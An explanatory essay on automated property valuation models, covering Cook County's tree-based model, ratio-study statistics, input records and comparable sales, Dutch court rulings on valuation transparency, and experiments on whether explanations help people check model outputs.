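# Designing AI-assisted decisions with visible inputs, verifiable outputs and human sign-off

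## What does an automated valuation do, and what is there to check?

An automated valuation model (AVM) is a computer model that uses past sales and a property's recorded features to estimate what the property would sell for. Tax offices use AVMs to set the values on which owners pay property tax, and mortgage lenders use them to judge whether a home is worth enough to secure a loan. Both decisions involve large sums for the household. People commonly propose four safeguards when a computer model informs a decision this important, in property or elsewhere: show the data behind the output, state how uncertain it is, let outsiders audit the logic, and have a person sign off on the result. How much each safeguard helps depends on what can go wrong in a valuation, which is easiest to see by following one house.

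### One house, from record to appeal

*Finding comps*, a tutorial from the Cook County Assessor's Office, explains the kind of model used to set tax values for homes in and around Chicago. Its example is a house from a public set of sales in Ames, Iowa. The input record, which is the data the model uses about this house, lists 1,629 square feet of living area, a lot of 13,830 square feet, a construction date of 1997, and codes for condition and neighborhood. From these, a very small model calculates a first estimate of $184,306 and adds a correction of $3,322, for a total of $187,627 after rounding. The house sold for $189,900, so the estimate was 1.2 percent low.

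In Cook County, such a figure would be a first draft. According to the Cook County Assessor's Office's *model-res-avm* (2023), the documentation of the working model, the office estimates what every home would have sold for on January 1 of the assessment year, evens out the values of near-identical townhouses, and rounds, typically to the nearest $1,000. The house would now be valued at $188,000. The office's *How Residential Property Is Valued* explains to owners that analysts then go through the estimates neighborhood by neighborhood and correct the values of individual homes. These analysts are reviewers, people who examine a model's output before it takes effect. A decision to change or reject the output is an override. When the analysts have finished a township, the office mails each owner a notice with the home's characteristics and value. An owner who disagrees can appeal.

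Before the notice goes out, someone has to approve the value. In sign-off, a named person accepts responsibility for an output and lets it take effect. The closest equivalent in Cook County's account covers a whole township at once. Sign-off is only as useful as the review before it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, and a reviewer who has it can sign thousands of values without testing any of them.

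### Two uses, and who is hurt by an error

A tax office values all the properties in an area at one date by a common method, which is called mass appraisal. Cook County's residential model covers about 1.1 million homes. Many offices still work in other ways. *2019 Survey on the Use of Automated Valuation Models (AVMs)* (Bidanset and Rakow, 2022) drew responses from 819 people in at least 400 government assessment offices, and only 16 percent reported using AVMs built on regression, a standard statistical method. That figure counts respondents, some of whom share an office, and because it dates from 2019, it is a weak guide to present use.

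A lender needs to know the value of the particular home that secures a loan, and traditionally an appraiser values it individually. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from US lenders, now waive the appraisal for some loans. Under Fannie Mae's *Value Acceptance* (2025), the company accepts the value that the lender submits, which is the contract price for a purchase and the lender's or borrower's own estimate for a refinancing. In September 2025, 16.5 percent of Freddie Mac's purchase loans and 11.9 percent of Fannie Mae's closed with such a waiver, according to the Appraisal Institute's *Appraisal Insights* (2025). The *2026 Market Update* in Working RE, an appraisers' trade magazine, reports that waivers peaked in 2021 at nearly half of all loans and are concentrated in low-risk, standardized lending, where automated models and existing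 data give lenders more confidence.

If a lender's valuation of a home is too high, the buyer may end up with a mortgage they cannot afford and a greater risk of foreclosure. If it is too low, owners cannot borrow against wealth they have, and sellers find it harder to move. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, describes both harms in *Algorithms, artificial intelligence, and fairness in home appraisals*. An inflated value also leaves lenders with less collateral than they think, and a low one can prevent a refinancing they wanted to make, as American Banker's *Mortgage lenders stick with Biden-era reappraisal guidance* notes.

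Homeowners pay too much property tax if their home is overvalued and too little if it is undervalued. Where the local government needs to raise a fixed sum, other taxpayers make up the shortfall from undervalued homes.

Appeals catch these errors unevenly. Owners have little reason to report a mistake that keeps their tax down, as the Cook County Assessor's Office acknowledges. *Mass Appraisal For The Masses*, from the newsletter Progress and Poverty, adds that wealthy owners protest most, so overvaluations of expensive homes are corrected quickly while those of cheap homes linger. This pushes assessments toward being regressive, meaning that cheap homes are valued too high relative to expensive ones. Mortgage borrowers can ask the lender to reconsider the value, as the CFPB's *Mortgage borrowers can challenge inaccurate appraisals through the reconsideration of value process* explains. Here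 too, a borrower who wants the loan has more reason to contest a low value than a high one.

### How a model learns prices from sales

The older method is a linear formula. The Cook County Assessor's Office gives an invented example: each square foot adds $50, each year of age subtracts $500, and a porch adds $5,000. By this formula, a house 200 square feet larger and ten years older than an otherwise identical neighbor is worth $5,000 more. Linear regression finds the dollar amounts that bring the formula's answers as close as possible to past sale prices, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared differences. Anyone with the formula and the input record can redo the arithmetic. A drawback of the formula in its simple form is that it applies the same $50 per square foot to a cottage by the lake and a bungalow by the highway.

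A decision tree instead sorts houses by a series of rules. One rule in the Ames example separates houses with no more than 1,224.5 square feet of living area from larger ones. Each path through the rules ends in a leaf, and all houses in the same leaf get the same value. A single tree is crude. It put the 1997 house in the same leaf as one built in 1959 and another built in 2008, and valued all three at $184,306. The county's data team concedes that an appraiser would probably laugh at using these as comparable sales, which are recent sales of similar properties that serve as evidence of value.

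Cook County's model improves on this with gradient boosting, which adds up many trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. In the tutorial, the second tree adds $3,322 to the estimate for the 1997 house and $10,207 to the one for the 2008 house, and subtracts $1,044 from the one for the smallest house. By the tenth tree, none of the ten other sales in the example has fallen in the same leaf as the 1997 house every time. The ten figures for that house sum to about $199,000, which is 4.8 percent above its sale price, although the first two trees together came within 1.2 percent. Training aims to reduce the error over many sales, so an added tree can make the estimate worse for a particular house.

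Cook County used linear regression, township by township, through 2018. After two years of mixing methods, it moved in 2021 to a single countywide model that adds together the outputs of decision trees. The Cook County Assessor's Office says it decided that performance mattered more than having a linear model that was easy to interpret. Nobody can now state a single price per bedroom, because an extra bedroom adds $50,000 to some homes and almost nothing to others. Bidanset and Rakow found that difficulty explaining results to taxpayers and staff was one obstacle to adopting automated valuation models (AVMs).

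### Measuring the error

Estimates can be graded against sale prices. The simplest grade is the median absolute percentage error. The error for each sale is the gap between estimate and price, whether over or under, as a percentage of the price. The median is the middle error across all the sales.

Assessors rely more on the ratio study, which divides each estimate by the sale price and examines the spread and pattern of the ratios. Their professional body, the International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO), is rewriting its guidance on these studies. The IAAO's *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2026) is an exposure draft. The 2013 version remains the recommended guidance until the board approves a final text, according to the IAAO's *Ratio Studies Exposure Draft* (2025), the notice for an earlier round of consultation. Five invented sales are enough to show the method, though a real study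 needs far more.

| Home | Estimate | Sale price | Ratio | Distance from median ratio | Error as % of price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $115,000 | $100,000 | 1.15 | 0.15 | 15 |
| B | $210,000 | $200,000 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 5 |
| C | $300,000 | $300,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| D | $380,000 | $400,000 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5 |
| E | $450,000 | $500,000 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10 |

The median absolute percentage error is 5 percent. The median ratio is 1.00, so the estimates as a group are neither high nor low. The coefficient of dispersion (COD) is the average distance of the ratios from their median, as a percentage of the median. Here the distances add to 0.35, the average is 0.07, and the COD is 7. The IAAO draft gives 5 to 15 as the acceptable range for homes in general.

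The price-related differential (PRD) tests whether cheap and expensive homes are valued at different ratios to their sale prices. It is the plain mean of the ratios divided by the weighted mean, which is the total of the estimates divided by the total of the prices. Here the plain mean is 1.01 and the weighted mean is $1,455,000 divided by $1,500,000, or 0.97, so the PRD is 1.04. *IAAO Standards*, a public summary from Santa Fe County, New Mexico, treats a PRD above 1.03 as a sign of regressive assessment. (One table in the 2026 draft reverses the division, but the draft's own sample report divides the mean by the weighted mean.) The five values pass the checks on level and spread, but the owner of home A would pay about 28 percent more tax per dollar of sale price than the owner of home E.

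The same combination occurs in practice. The Idaho State Tax Commission (2026) reported that 9.8 percent of the property categories it tested in 2025 failed on the COD and 43.2 percent failed on the PRD. Some of those PRD failures may be false alarms, since a few very expensive sales can distort the PRD. The IAAO draft warns of this weakness and ranks first a new measure that compares the median ratio of the lowest-valued group of homes with that of the highest-valued group.

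No single statistic is enough to check a set of valuations. The COD would be zero if every estimate were exactly 20 percent too high. It would also be zero if the office copied each sale price into its records, a practice that assessors call sales chasing and that does not make the values of unsold homes more accurate. Progress and Poverty shows why an honest office should never expect a COD of zero. In its invented market, prices rise by $40,000 a year, and five correct January values still produce a COD of 5.5 because they are tested against sales from different points in the previous year. The IAAO draft therefore treats a COD below the range as a warning. It also states that ratio statistics cannot be used to judge the value of an individual property, so a good ratio study cannot settle an owner's complaint that their own value is wrong.

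### Where errors enter

Most of the error sources below appear in the Cook County Assessor's Office's unusually candid list of its model's weaknesses. The third column gives the safeguard that should catch each one. The confidence range mentioned there is an interval around the estimate that should contain the true value with a stated probability.

| Where the error enters | Example | Safeguard |
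| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong record | A clerk mistypes the floor area | Show the input record to the reviewer and the owner |
| Missing feature | The model has no usable data on condition, so a run-down mansion gets a sound mansion's value | Show which features are missing; have a reviewer who knows the house |
| Unrepresentative sales | A parent sells to a child at a discount; few cheap homes sell in a rich township | Audit the sales data; widen the confidence range where sales are thin |
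| Model | The estimates smooth over a sharp price drop between neighboring blocks | Audit the logic; run ratio studies by area and price band |
| Rounding | $187,627 becomes $188,000 | Publish the rule so that an auditor can repeat it |
| Human change | An analyst or appeals officer overrides a good estimate | Require sign-off by a named person, with reasons |

These sources differ greatly in importance. Rounding to the nearest $1,000 moves a value by at most $500, or 1 percent of a $50,000 home. Missing features seem to be the hardest problem. Cook County does record condition, but over 98 percent of its homes have the same entry, and its staff can see buildings only from the outside. An owner can check the input record, find nothing false in it, and still have a bad valuation. In the last row, the person meant to catch the model's errors can also introduce new ones.

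### What a later sale can settle

Valuation is a good test case for these safeguards because the result can sometimes be checked. A house may sell a few months after its valuation, and anyone with access to the sale price, which twelve US states restrict, can compare it with the model's and the reviewer's figures. An employer, by contrast, never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

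Most homes do not sell in a given year. Cook County trains its model on roughly 400,000 sales from nine years and applies it to 1.1 million homes, so about one home in 25 supplies a usable price each year. Those homes may not be typical, because owners paint and renovate before they sell and the county does not collect that information. A single price is also imperfect evidence, since identical houses on the same street sell for different amounts depending on who wants them. The IAAO draft allows conclusions about unsold homes only if the office valued them the same way as sold ones and the sample is otherwise representative. Even then, the conclusions apply only to the group. The owner of an unsold home has no sale price to compare with the valuation, and has to judge it from its record, its stated uncertainty and the work of whoever reviewed it.

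## Which data should be shown beside a valuation?

The owner of an unsold home can start by checking the input record, because this requires no knowledge of statistics. Owners know how many bathrooms they have, and the model uses whatever number is on file.

Owners need more than a list of features and values, though. The record should also give the source and date of each entry, since a floor area from last year's building plans deserves more trust than one that a clerk copied from a card in 1997. It should mark the fields that were empty and those that the office filled with an estimate (imputed). It should also list the features that the model leaves out and why, or owners will assume that the valuation accounts for problems such as a leaking roof. Owners also need to know how to correct a mistake. The table shows part of such a record for the Ames house from the Cook County tutorial.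 All the entries except the living area are invented.

| Feature | Entry | Source and date | Did the model use it? | If it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Living area | 1,629 sq ft | Builder's plans, 1997 | Yes | Send plans or a measurement |
| Basement | Unfinished | No record; the office filled in the commonest entry on the street | Yes, as an estimate | Send dated photos |
| Distance to a station | 0.8 miles | Transit agency's map, January 2026 | Yes | Report the map error |
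| Condition | Average | View from the street, 2019 | No; nearly every home has this entry | Send photos with an appeal |
| Kitchen quality | None | The office cannot see interiors | No | Send photos with an appeal |
| Crime | None | The office has no reliable countywide figures | No; other features overlap with it | Nothing to correct |

Owners can tell from the reasons for leaving a feature out whether they have anything to add. The Cook County Assessor's Office omits kitchens because it cannot observe them, so an owner with a ruined kitchen has information that the office lacks. It omits crime partly because crime is correlated with income and neighborhood, which are already in the model. If the office is right, an owner who worries about crime can add little. The office similarly argues that the model's neighborhood adjustment should capture the effect of an eyesore on the street. This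 argument is less convincing, because an adjustment for a whole neighborhood can spread the effect of one derelict building over both the house next door and a house half a mile away.

### What Cook County shows

Cook County publishes its model's code, but few owners can read it. In September 2025 the Cook County Assessor's Office added the Home Value Report, a web page for each home. The page shows physical features such as square footage and age, location features such as school district and flood risk, and the five most significant sales, according to the office's launch announcement, *Does Location Really Matter?* (2025). A score indicates which data mattered most. The page covers single-family homes and buildings of up to six units, according to the office's *Home Value Report*, and by 2026 it included the latest reassessment of every part of the county.

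Such pages are quick to produce once the method exists. Chi Hack Night's *Generating 1.9 Million Static Web Pages to Explore How the Cook County* announced a talk to a Chicago civic technology group in which the office's data team described generating the whole set in roughly an hour. Each page lists about 100 features.

The Cook County Assessor's Office knows less about each house than the model's 100 features suggest. It tracks around 40 characteristics of individual properties but can use only about 25 of them in the model, because the data on the rest are too sparse, too dirty or too unbalanced. Condition is too unbalanced because its entries are nearly all the same. Most of the 100 features must therefore describe the surroundings or the market. The office has no usable data on the quality of finishes, recent remodeling, electrical systems, views or pools, and it learns about interiors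 only through building permits. Two otherwise identical houses on a street will have identical records even if one has a new kitchen and the other has dry rot.

Better data on condition would also help to explain who is affected by valuation errors. Zhu, Neal and Young compared automated valuations in majority-Black and majority-White neighborhoods in the United States. They found that adding data on property condition and using more sophisticated machine learning gave a more accurate account of the size of the errors and what contributed to them. If a record shows condition as "not used", owners at least know where to look for a possible source of error.

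Many of the location features come from other organizations. Flood risk figures come from First Street (a private supplier of climate data), airport noise figures from monitoring stations, and neighborhood income figures from five-year census averages. The Cook County Assessor's Office's *Lyons Township* explains that the sale prices come from a state system for recording property transfers. An owner who disputes one of these figures may have to take it up with the supplier, so they need to know who it is.

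The office's own records contain errors for two main reasons. Staff make mistakes when they digitize paper records, though the Cook County Assessor's Office considers this relatively rare. Some of the systems that should register changes to a building are also slow or unreliable. An error in one home's record can affect the valuations of other homes. If the record misses a large extension and the house sells for a high price, the model is trained on what looks like an expensive small house, and may overvalue small houses nearby.

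Owners can appeal to correct a recorded characteristic, using record cards or dated photos as evidence. The Cook County Assessor's Office warns that a minor error does not necessarily make the assessment wrong. For example, in the tutorial's first tree, the leaf that held the 1,629-square-foot house also held homes of 1,571 and 2,110 square feet. A correction of 30 square feet would probably have left the house in the same leaf.

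The Home Value Report describes the model's estimate, but analysts may since have changed both the value and the recorded characteristics, a problem that better data would not fix. The Cook County Assessor's Office says in a disclaimer that the page is for educational purposes and may not match the notice the owner receives. The owner pays tax on the value in the notice. A complete record would show the model's entry, the final entry and the reason for any difference.

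The display should also identify the version of the model. In 2024 a data problem caused the Cook County Assessor's Office to omit some sales from the first final model. The office kept that model's values for two Chicago townships and used a corrected model for the rest of the city. The office said the effect on values was extremely small, but anyone trying to reproduce an estimate would need to know which model produced it.

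### Recovering comparable sales from the trees

The five sales in the report answer a question that owners often ask: which comparable sales did you use? The model has no list of comparables to hand over, so the Cook County Assessor's Office developed a way to reconstruct one. It relies on the fact that homes in the same leaf, or end node, have followed the same path through that tree's rules. The method has four steps:

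1. Run the target home through every tree and note the leaf where it ends up.
2. Do the same for each past sale in the training data.
3. For each sale, count the trees in which it shares a leaf with the target.
4. Divide the count by the number of trees, and list the sales with the highest scores.

The tutorial applies this to the Ames house with ten trees and ten candidate sales.

| Home | Living area (sq ft) | Year built | Neighborhood code | Shared end nodes | Sale price |
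| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 1,629 | 1997 | 6 | | $189,900 |
| Sale 3 | 1,604 | 1998 | 6 | 6 of 10 | $195,500 |
| Sale 62 | 1,661 | 1998 | 1 | 6 of 10 | $224,900 |
| Sale 70 | 1,652 | 1994 | 12 | 5 of 10 | $203,135 |
| Sale 84 | 1,571 | 1993 | 6 | 5 of 10 | $178,000 |
| Sale 14 | 1,960 | 2002 | 6 | 2 of 10 | $216,500 |
| Sale 21 | 2,110 | 1994 | 9 | 2 of 10 | $205,000 |
| Sale 48 | 1,675 | 1959 | 18 | 2 of 10 | $173,000 |
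| Sale 60 | 1,978 | 2003 | 1 | 2 of 10 | $318,000 |
| Sale 61 | 2,098 | 1997 | 1 | 2 of 10 | $240,000 |
| Sale 55 | 1,694 | 2008 | 1 | 1 of 10 | $245,350 |

Sales 3 and 62 score highest, and both closely resemble the target in size and age. Sale 55 is also close in size but scores lowest. According to the data team, this is because the year of construction predicts price well and so appears in many of the rules, which separate a house built in 2008 from one built in 1997. Nobody has to decide in advance how much age should count relative to floor area. A feature that does not help predict prices will rarely appear in a rule, and so will rarely separate two homes.

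The list therefore also reflects the model's blind spots. The tutorial describes sale 62 as nearly identical to the target, yet it is in a different neighborhood and sold for $35,000 more. All four sales in neighborhood 1 fetched at least $224,900, while the others fetched at most $216,500. An owner in neighborhood 6 would have good reason to object to sale 62 as a comparable. That objection would also give the data team a useful hint, since the method is partly meant to diagnose problems with the model.

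The published counts do not fully match the tutorial's dollar figures. Sale 3 receives the same amount as the target in nine of the ten trees, but the tutorial lists six shared nodes for it. Two different leaves can carry the same amount by chance, but in the fourth tree all eleven homes receive $1,779 and the tutorial still marks six of the sales as mismatches. Counting equal amounts instead keeps the same four sales at the top, but the house from 1959 comes fifth and the one from 2008 rises into a tie with four others. The example explains the method well enough, but its exact scores are doubtful.

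Even with correct counts, someone has to choose how to score the trees. A plain count gives each tree the same weight, although in this example the first contributes $184,306 to the target's estimate and the last only $605. The Home Value Report at first used a variant that ignored trees that had increased the error for the sales in the training data. After a test run in October 2025, Jean Cochrane, then the office's interim director of data science, proposed switching to the plain count in *Switch to using fully unweighted significant sales algorithm* because it seemed to perform better. A change in the scoring method can therefore change an owner's five "most significant" sales without changing the valuation.

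After training the model, the Cook County Assessor's Office identified these sales by working out which past sales had followed similar paths to the house's through the model's rules. The model didn't pick them itself, as the office makes clear in the model's documentation. The office's *HomeVal* (2024), which documents the report itself, calls the reports experimental. The announcement to owners was less precise, and described the five as sales that the model had used to value the house.

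The difference matters when an owner finds a problem with one of the five sales. Suppose a parent sold the house to a child at an inflated price. In a traditional appraisal based on a handful of comparables, that could invalidate the valuation. Here, hundreds of thousands of other sales also shaped the rules, so removing one would probably change little, though only retraining the model without it would confirm that. Bad sales are still worth reporting because they are common. In a presentation, the Cook County Assessor's Office (2024) estimated that the professional guidelines on invalid sales would exclude about one sale in ten.

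The method also takes a lot of computing. Comparing all 1.1 million homes with all 400,000 sales would mean checking 440 billion pairs across every tree. The data team considers this manageable with careful programming.

### What feature contributions add

A feature contribution is the part of one estimate that a method attributes to one input. Cook County uses SHAP, which starts from the model's average estimate and divides the difference between that average and a particular home's estimate among the inputs. Suppose the average is $200,000 and a large home by the lake is estimated at $300,000. The estimate would be $230,000 if only the size were known and $240,000 if only the location were known. If we add size first, it accounts for $30,000 and location for the remaining $70,000. If we add location first, it accounts for $40,000 and size for $60,000. SHAP averages over the possible orders,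 which attributes $45,000 of the $100,000 difference to size and $55,000 to location.

Since its 2022 model, the Cook County Assessor's Office has calculated SHAP values for every home, which are the contributions of individual characteristics to its estimated value. The office can use these to tell an owner, in its own example, that being close to Lake Michigan added $5,000 to the home's value. But its data team considers SHAP values unintuitive for the average person, which is one reason it developed the list of sales.

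They are also easy to misread as prices. In the invented example, size contributed $45,000. But if the record were wrong and the lake home were of ordinary size, the estimate would fall by $60,000, to about $240,000. To find out how much an error changes the estimate, the office has to correct the entry and run the model again. A button that did this for the owner would be more useful than either kind of explanation, at least for deciding whether to appeal.

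Contributions and comparable sales help reveal different errors. If the record lists a garage that does not exist, a large contribution from the garage shows which entry is wrong, whereas the five sales might all look reasonable. Contributions can't reveal a feature missing from the model's data, such as a leaking roof. The sales are more useful in that case, because an owner who looks them up and finds five renovated homes can see what the record is missing.

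### What Dutch courts let owners demand

Cook County chose to publish all this, but in the Netherlands owners have gone to court over how much they can demand. Dutch municipalities use computer models to estimate the value of every home each year, under a law known as the WOZ. Kastelein (2023), in *Van black box naar glass box* ("From black box to glass box"), traces the leading case. The owner of a parsonage objected to its valuation and asked for the municipality's land-price scales, which set out what a plot is worth and how that figure is worked out. The municipality handed them over only on appeal. The district court accepted the valuation but ordered the municipality to pay costs for withholding the scales, and the appeal court also ordered it to pay costs. The municipality then argued before the Supreme Court that the disclosure rule in the valuation law limited the broader one in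 general administrative law.

The Supreme Court rejected this on August 17, 2018, in ruling ECLI:NL:HR:2018:1316. It held that when a decision results wholly or partly from an automated process, a citizen may want to check the choices, data and assumptions behind it and dispute them with reasons. The authority must then make these transparent and verifiable, because otherwise the two sides would not be on an equal footing. According to Kastelein, a municipality cannot answer a challenge by saying that the value simply comes out of the model.

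The Dutch standard requires more than a record of inputs. An owner can demand to see the plot size, which is data, and also the land-price scale that converts it into euros, which is closer to a choice or an assumption. Cook County's decision trees contain no such scale, so a court applying the Dutch standard to them would have to decide what counts as an adequate substitute. A list of reconstructed sales might not be enough.

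A later case showed that a court can uphold a valuation even when the municipality fails to meet the standard. AlgorithmWatch's *Dutch city uses algorithm to assess home value, but has no idea* reports on a dispute in Castricum, a seaside town that had valued a home at €320,000 in 2016. The owner claimed that an earthquake had damaged the house and demanded to know how the municipality had reached that figure, but it could not tell him. In February 2020 the Amsterdam court of appeal found that this breached the law and ordered the municipality to pay the court costs. It still upheld the valuation because the price per square meter matched that of homes sold nearby around 2016.

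Marlies van Eck, a legal scholar at Radboud University, told AlgorithmWatch that the court should have annulled the assessment. She thought the case showed that breaking the Supreme Court's principle has no legal consequences, and that judges might now accept any black-box result that looks reasonable.

The court's approach has some merit. The legal question was what the house was worth, and nearby sales are good evidence of that, whatever the software did. The owner's story was also weak. The earthquake was a magnitude 2 tremor 10 kilometers away in 1997, and he had turned down nine offers of an inspection. But nearby sales could only show that the value was right for a typical house in the area, and the dispute was about whether this house was in worse condition. The municipality replied that its calculation already took the condition into account, but it could not explain that calculation.

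Later disputes, which Kastelein reviews, concern details such as the land-price scales and the percentages that municipalities use to adjust older sale prices to the valuation date. One case, about a school, raised the question of who must prove that a borrowed figure is right. The tax office had valued the building at €10,189,000 and the owner at €7,858,000. They differed over the residual value, which is what the building would still be worth at the end of its expected life. The tax office had taken its percentages from a national guide that shows no support for them. In an opinion from the Parket bij de Hoge Raad (2023), the office that advises the Supreme Court, Advocate General R.J. Koopman argued that the burden of proof should stay with the tax office when an owner disputes such a figure in general terms. The opinion does not bind the court, but it is relevant to the source column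 of an input record, because naming a guide there would be of little use if nobody can say where the guide's numbers come from.

### The new Dutch valuation report

Dutch municipalities also have a practical reason to show owners better records. According to Kastelein, owners contested the values of 205,000 homes in 2022, up from 160,000 in 2019, and no-cure-no-pay agents handled about half of the 2022 cases. An official analysis on Internetconsultatie.nl, the government's consultation website, found that municipal records often do not match the actual homes, which makes it worthwhile to object on that ground. The mismatches are mainly in secondary features, such as quality and state of repair. The valuation reports owners receive also differ between municipalities.

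The government responded with a regulation in the official gazette, Staatscourant (2025). After each sale, municipalities must verify with the new owner the data that affect the home's value, and they must check secondary features at least every five years. They must also use a new standard valuation report. Its contents become mandatory on January 1, 2027, according to *Verificatie objectkenmerken* (2026), a presentation by the Waarderingskamer, the national regulator of these valuations. The report may list up to five supporting sales, the same number as in Cook County.

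The new report also shows where official records conflict. The floor area in the national building register can differ from the one in the valuation, so owners may find one figure on the public website for home values and another in their report. The regulator, the Waarderingskamer, calls this undesirable in *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026). Its *Verificatie objectkenmerken, modernisering taxatieverslag & invoering uitvoeringsregeling* (2026) explains that the new report therefore gives both figures. Showing both figures seems a good idea for any input record, since a conflict between two sources is often the easiest sign of an error to spot.

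Some municipalities show owners the provisional value and the data behind it before setting the final value. Owners can report mistakes and get a reply. An owner who catches a wrong floor area at this stage does not need to file a formal objection. More than a quarter of Dutch municipalities offered this by 2022, according to *Opschalingsanalyse e-WOZ* (2022), a study for VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities.

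Showing more data can also mislead. In *Internetconsultatie Wijziging Uitvoeringsregeling instructie waardebepaling Wet waardering onroerende zaken*, a response to the consultation on the new rules, the respondent objected to printing a home's energy label because readers would assume that it feeds directly into the value, and said the labels are still too unreliable for that. BWB, a regional tax body, asked the government in its response, *Internetconsultatie wijziging Uitvoeringsregeling*, to require valuations to show only the features they used, but every supporting sale, whether there were one or six. A column showing whether the model used each feature would keep readers from making the wrong assumption about energy labels without hiding any data.

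Not everything fits on a report for one home. DOWR, which handles local taxes for Deventer and two neighboring municipalities, explains its model and checks in a general public document, *Verantwoordingsdocument 2026* (2026), and refers owners to the individual report for their own figures. Owners who want more detail will still have to ask for it. The finance ministry's draft *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën van PM tot wijziging* (2025) would let them request the land-price scales and any supporting sales that the report leaves out. As of March 2026, the regulator and the ministry had not yet agreed which extra data, particularly which further sales, municipalities should provide on request.

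## When can a reviewer verify an output?

A municipality's land-price scales show an owner how it calculated a figure, while the supporting sales help the owner judge whether the figure is right. People call both of these explanations, which makes them easy to confuse. A reviewer who sees that a model added $45,000 for the size of a house learns how the model reached its estimate, but still doesn't know what a buyer would pay.

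### The apartment-price experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people use it well. In four experiments, 3,800 people in the United States estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model's prediction. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not pick a convenient comparison afterwards.

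In the first experiment, about 1,000 of the 1,250 participants had a model, and the rest had none. The researchers randomly varied two things about the model. It used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the square footage, or eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Half of the participants with each model saw its formula, with a dollar amount for each feature, and half saw only its prediction. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and with one exception the two models gave the same rounded prediction. Any difference between these four groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

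Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the real price of each, and then judged twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were included to make the models err. One was a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, and the other was an invented one-bedroom with three. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they badly overvalued these apartments. Some participants could see the formula, which showed the cause of the error.

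Seeing a short formula made people better at guessing what the model would predict, but it did not make them follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where they would have been more accurate if they had copied its prediction instead of adjusting it. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who saw only the output. On the apartment with two bathrooms, people with a model made larger errors than people without one, and those who saw the formula did worse than those who saw only the output.

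The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case Manhattan prices had confused the original participants. The results were nearly the same.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of the visible formula disappeared. Making their own estimates first may have forced them to look properly at each apartment. They could also see their own first estimate when they revised their answers, whereas people in the earlier experiments saw their guess of the model's estimate. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which mattered.

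The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested attention directly. It used two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The smaller apartment was only 350 square feet, and the formula added $1.05 million for its bathrooms and $350,000 for its floor area. Half the participants saw a red message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They moved further from the model's predictions than people without the message, and being able to see the formula no longer made a significant difference. Without the message, the visible formula again made people worse at correcting the model's error.

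Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. They suggest warning users about unusual cases and hiding the model's workings until someone asks for them. Such warnings would be harder to provide in an assessor's office than in the experiment, where the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. Software can flag an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom because both numbers are in the record, but it can't flag dry rot that nobody has recorded.

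The researchers found these trap apartments by reading the formula and working out where it would fail. So the visible formula was useful to people who had time to study the model. The participants, however, were members of the public looking at one apartment, and they were paid the same however accurate they were. A professional appraiser might have noticed the third bathroom immediately.

A newer test suggests that the flat fee was not the whole problem. In an experiment reported in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), 421 people estimated the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, and earned more for accuracy. Each person valued twelve houses alone, then revised the figures after seeing a model's predictions. For the first of two models, adding SHAP feature contributions, the method Cook County uses, made no measurable difference. The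 average error fell by 5.96 percentage points among people who saw only the predictions and by 5.88 points among those who also saw the contributions.

Another group saw the same contributions with highlights on the features where the model had information that people tended to lack, and their error fell by 6.94 points. The researchers had created that gap by disguising the year of remodeling and the quality of materials as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", which the model could use but people could not interpret. With the second model, which did not use these two features, the highlighted display reduced the error by only 5.31 points. Such highlights may help when the model has information that the reviewer lacks. In property tax, the more common problem is that the owner or a local appraiser knows something the model does not, such as that the kitchen is ruined.

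### Checking has to be cheaper than redoing the work

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a general reason for such results. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Their standard example is a large maze, where finding a way out is slow, but anyone can check whether a route drawn by the computer crosses a wall. A list of feature contributions gives a reviewer no comparable check, because it can look sensible when the valuation is wrong or odd when the valuation is right.

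Fok and Weld classified 29 earlier tests, on tasks from predicting stock prices to treating sepsis, by whether the explanation let people verify the computer's answer. It did in five tests, and in all five the person and the computer together beat either one alone. In 21 of the other 24, including the apartment experiments, the team failed to beat the better partner. In the remaining three, the team beat the better partner even without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the classification themselves, and most of the results were already published. It would be more convincing if they had predicted the results beforehand.

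Valuation is closer to a variant of the maze with three exits, where the computer has to say which exit is nearest. Drawing the route to one exit does not help much, because the reader can't tell whether the others are closer. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help. A list of comparable sales has the same problem. Five sales at about $190,000 support a valuation of $190,000 only if the reviewer also knows what the similar houses left off the list sold for.

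Their argument also implies that an explanation can be useful without being faithful (describing how the model reached its answer). Cook County's five reconstructed "significant sales" describe the calculation poorly, but they are real sales, so an owner can look up each house and compare it with their own. The full set of decision trees would be faithful, but almost no owner could use it.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found a way to measure the effort of checking. They argue that people weigh this effort against what they gain by being right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking it.

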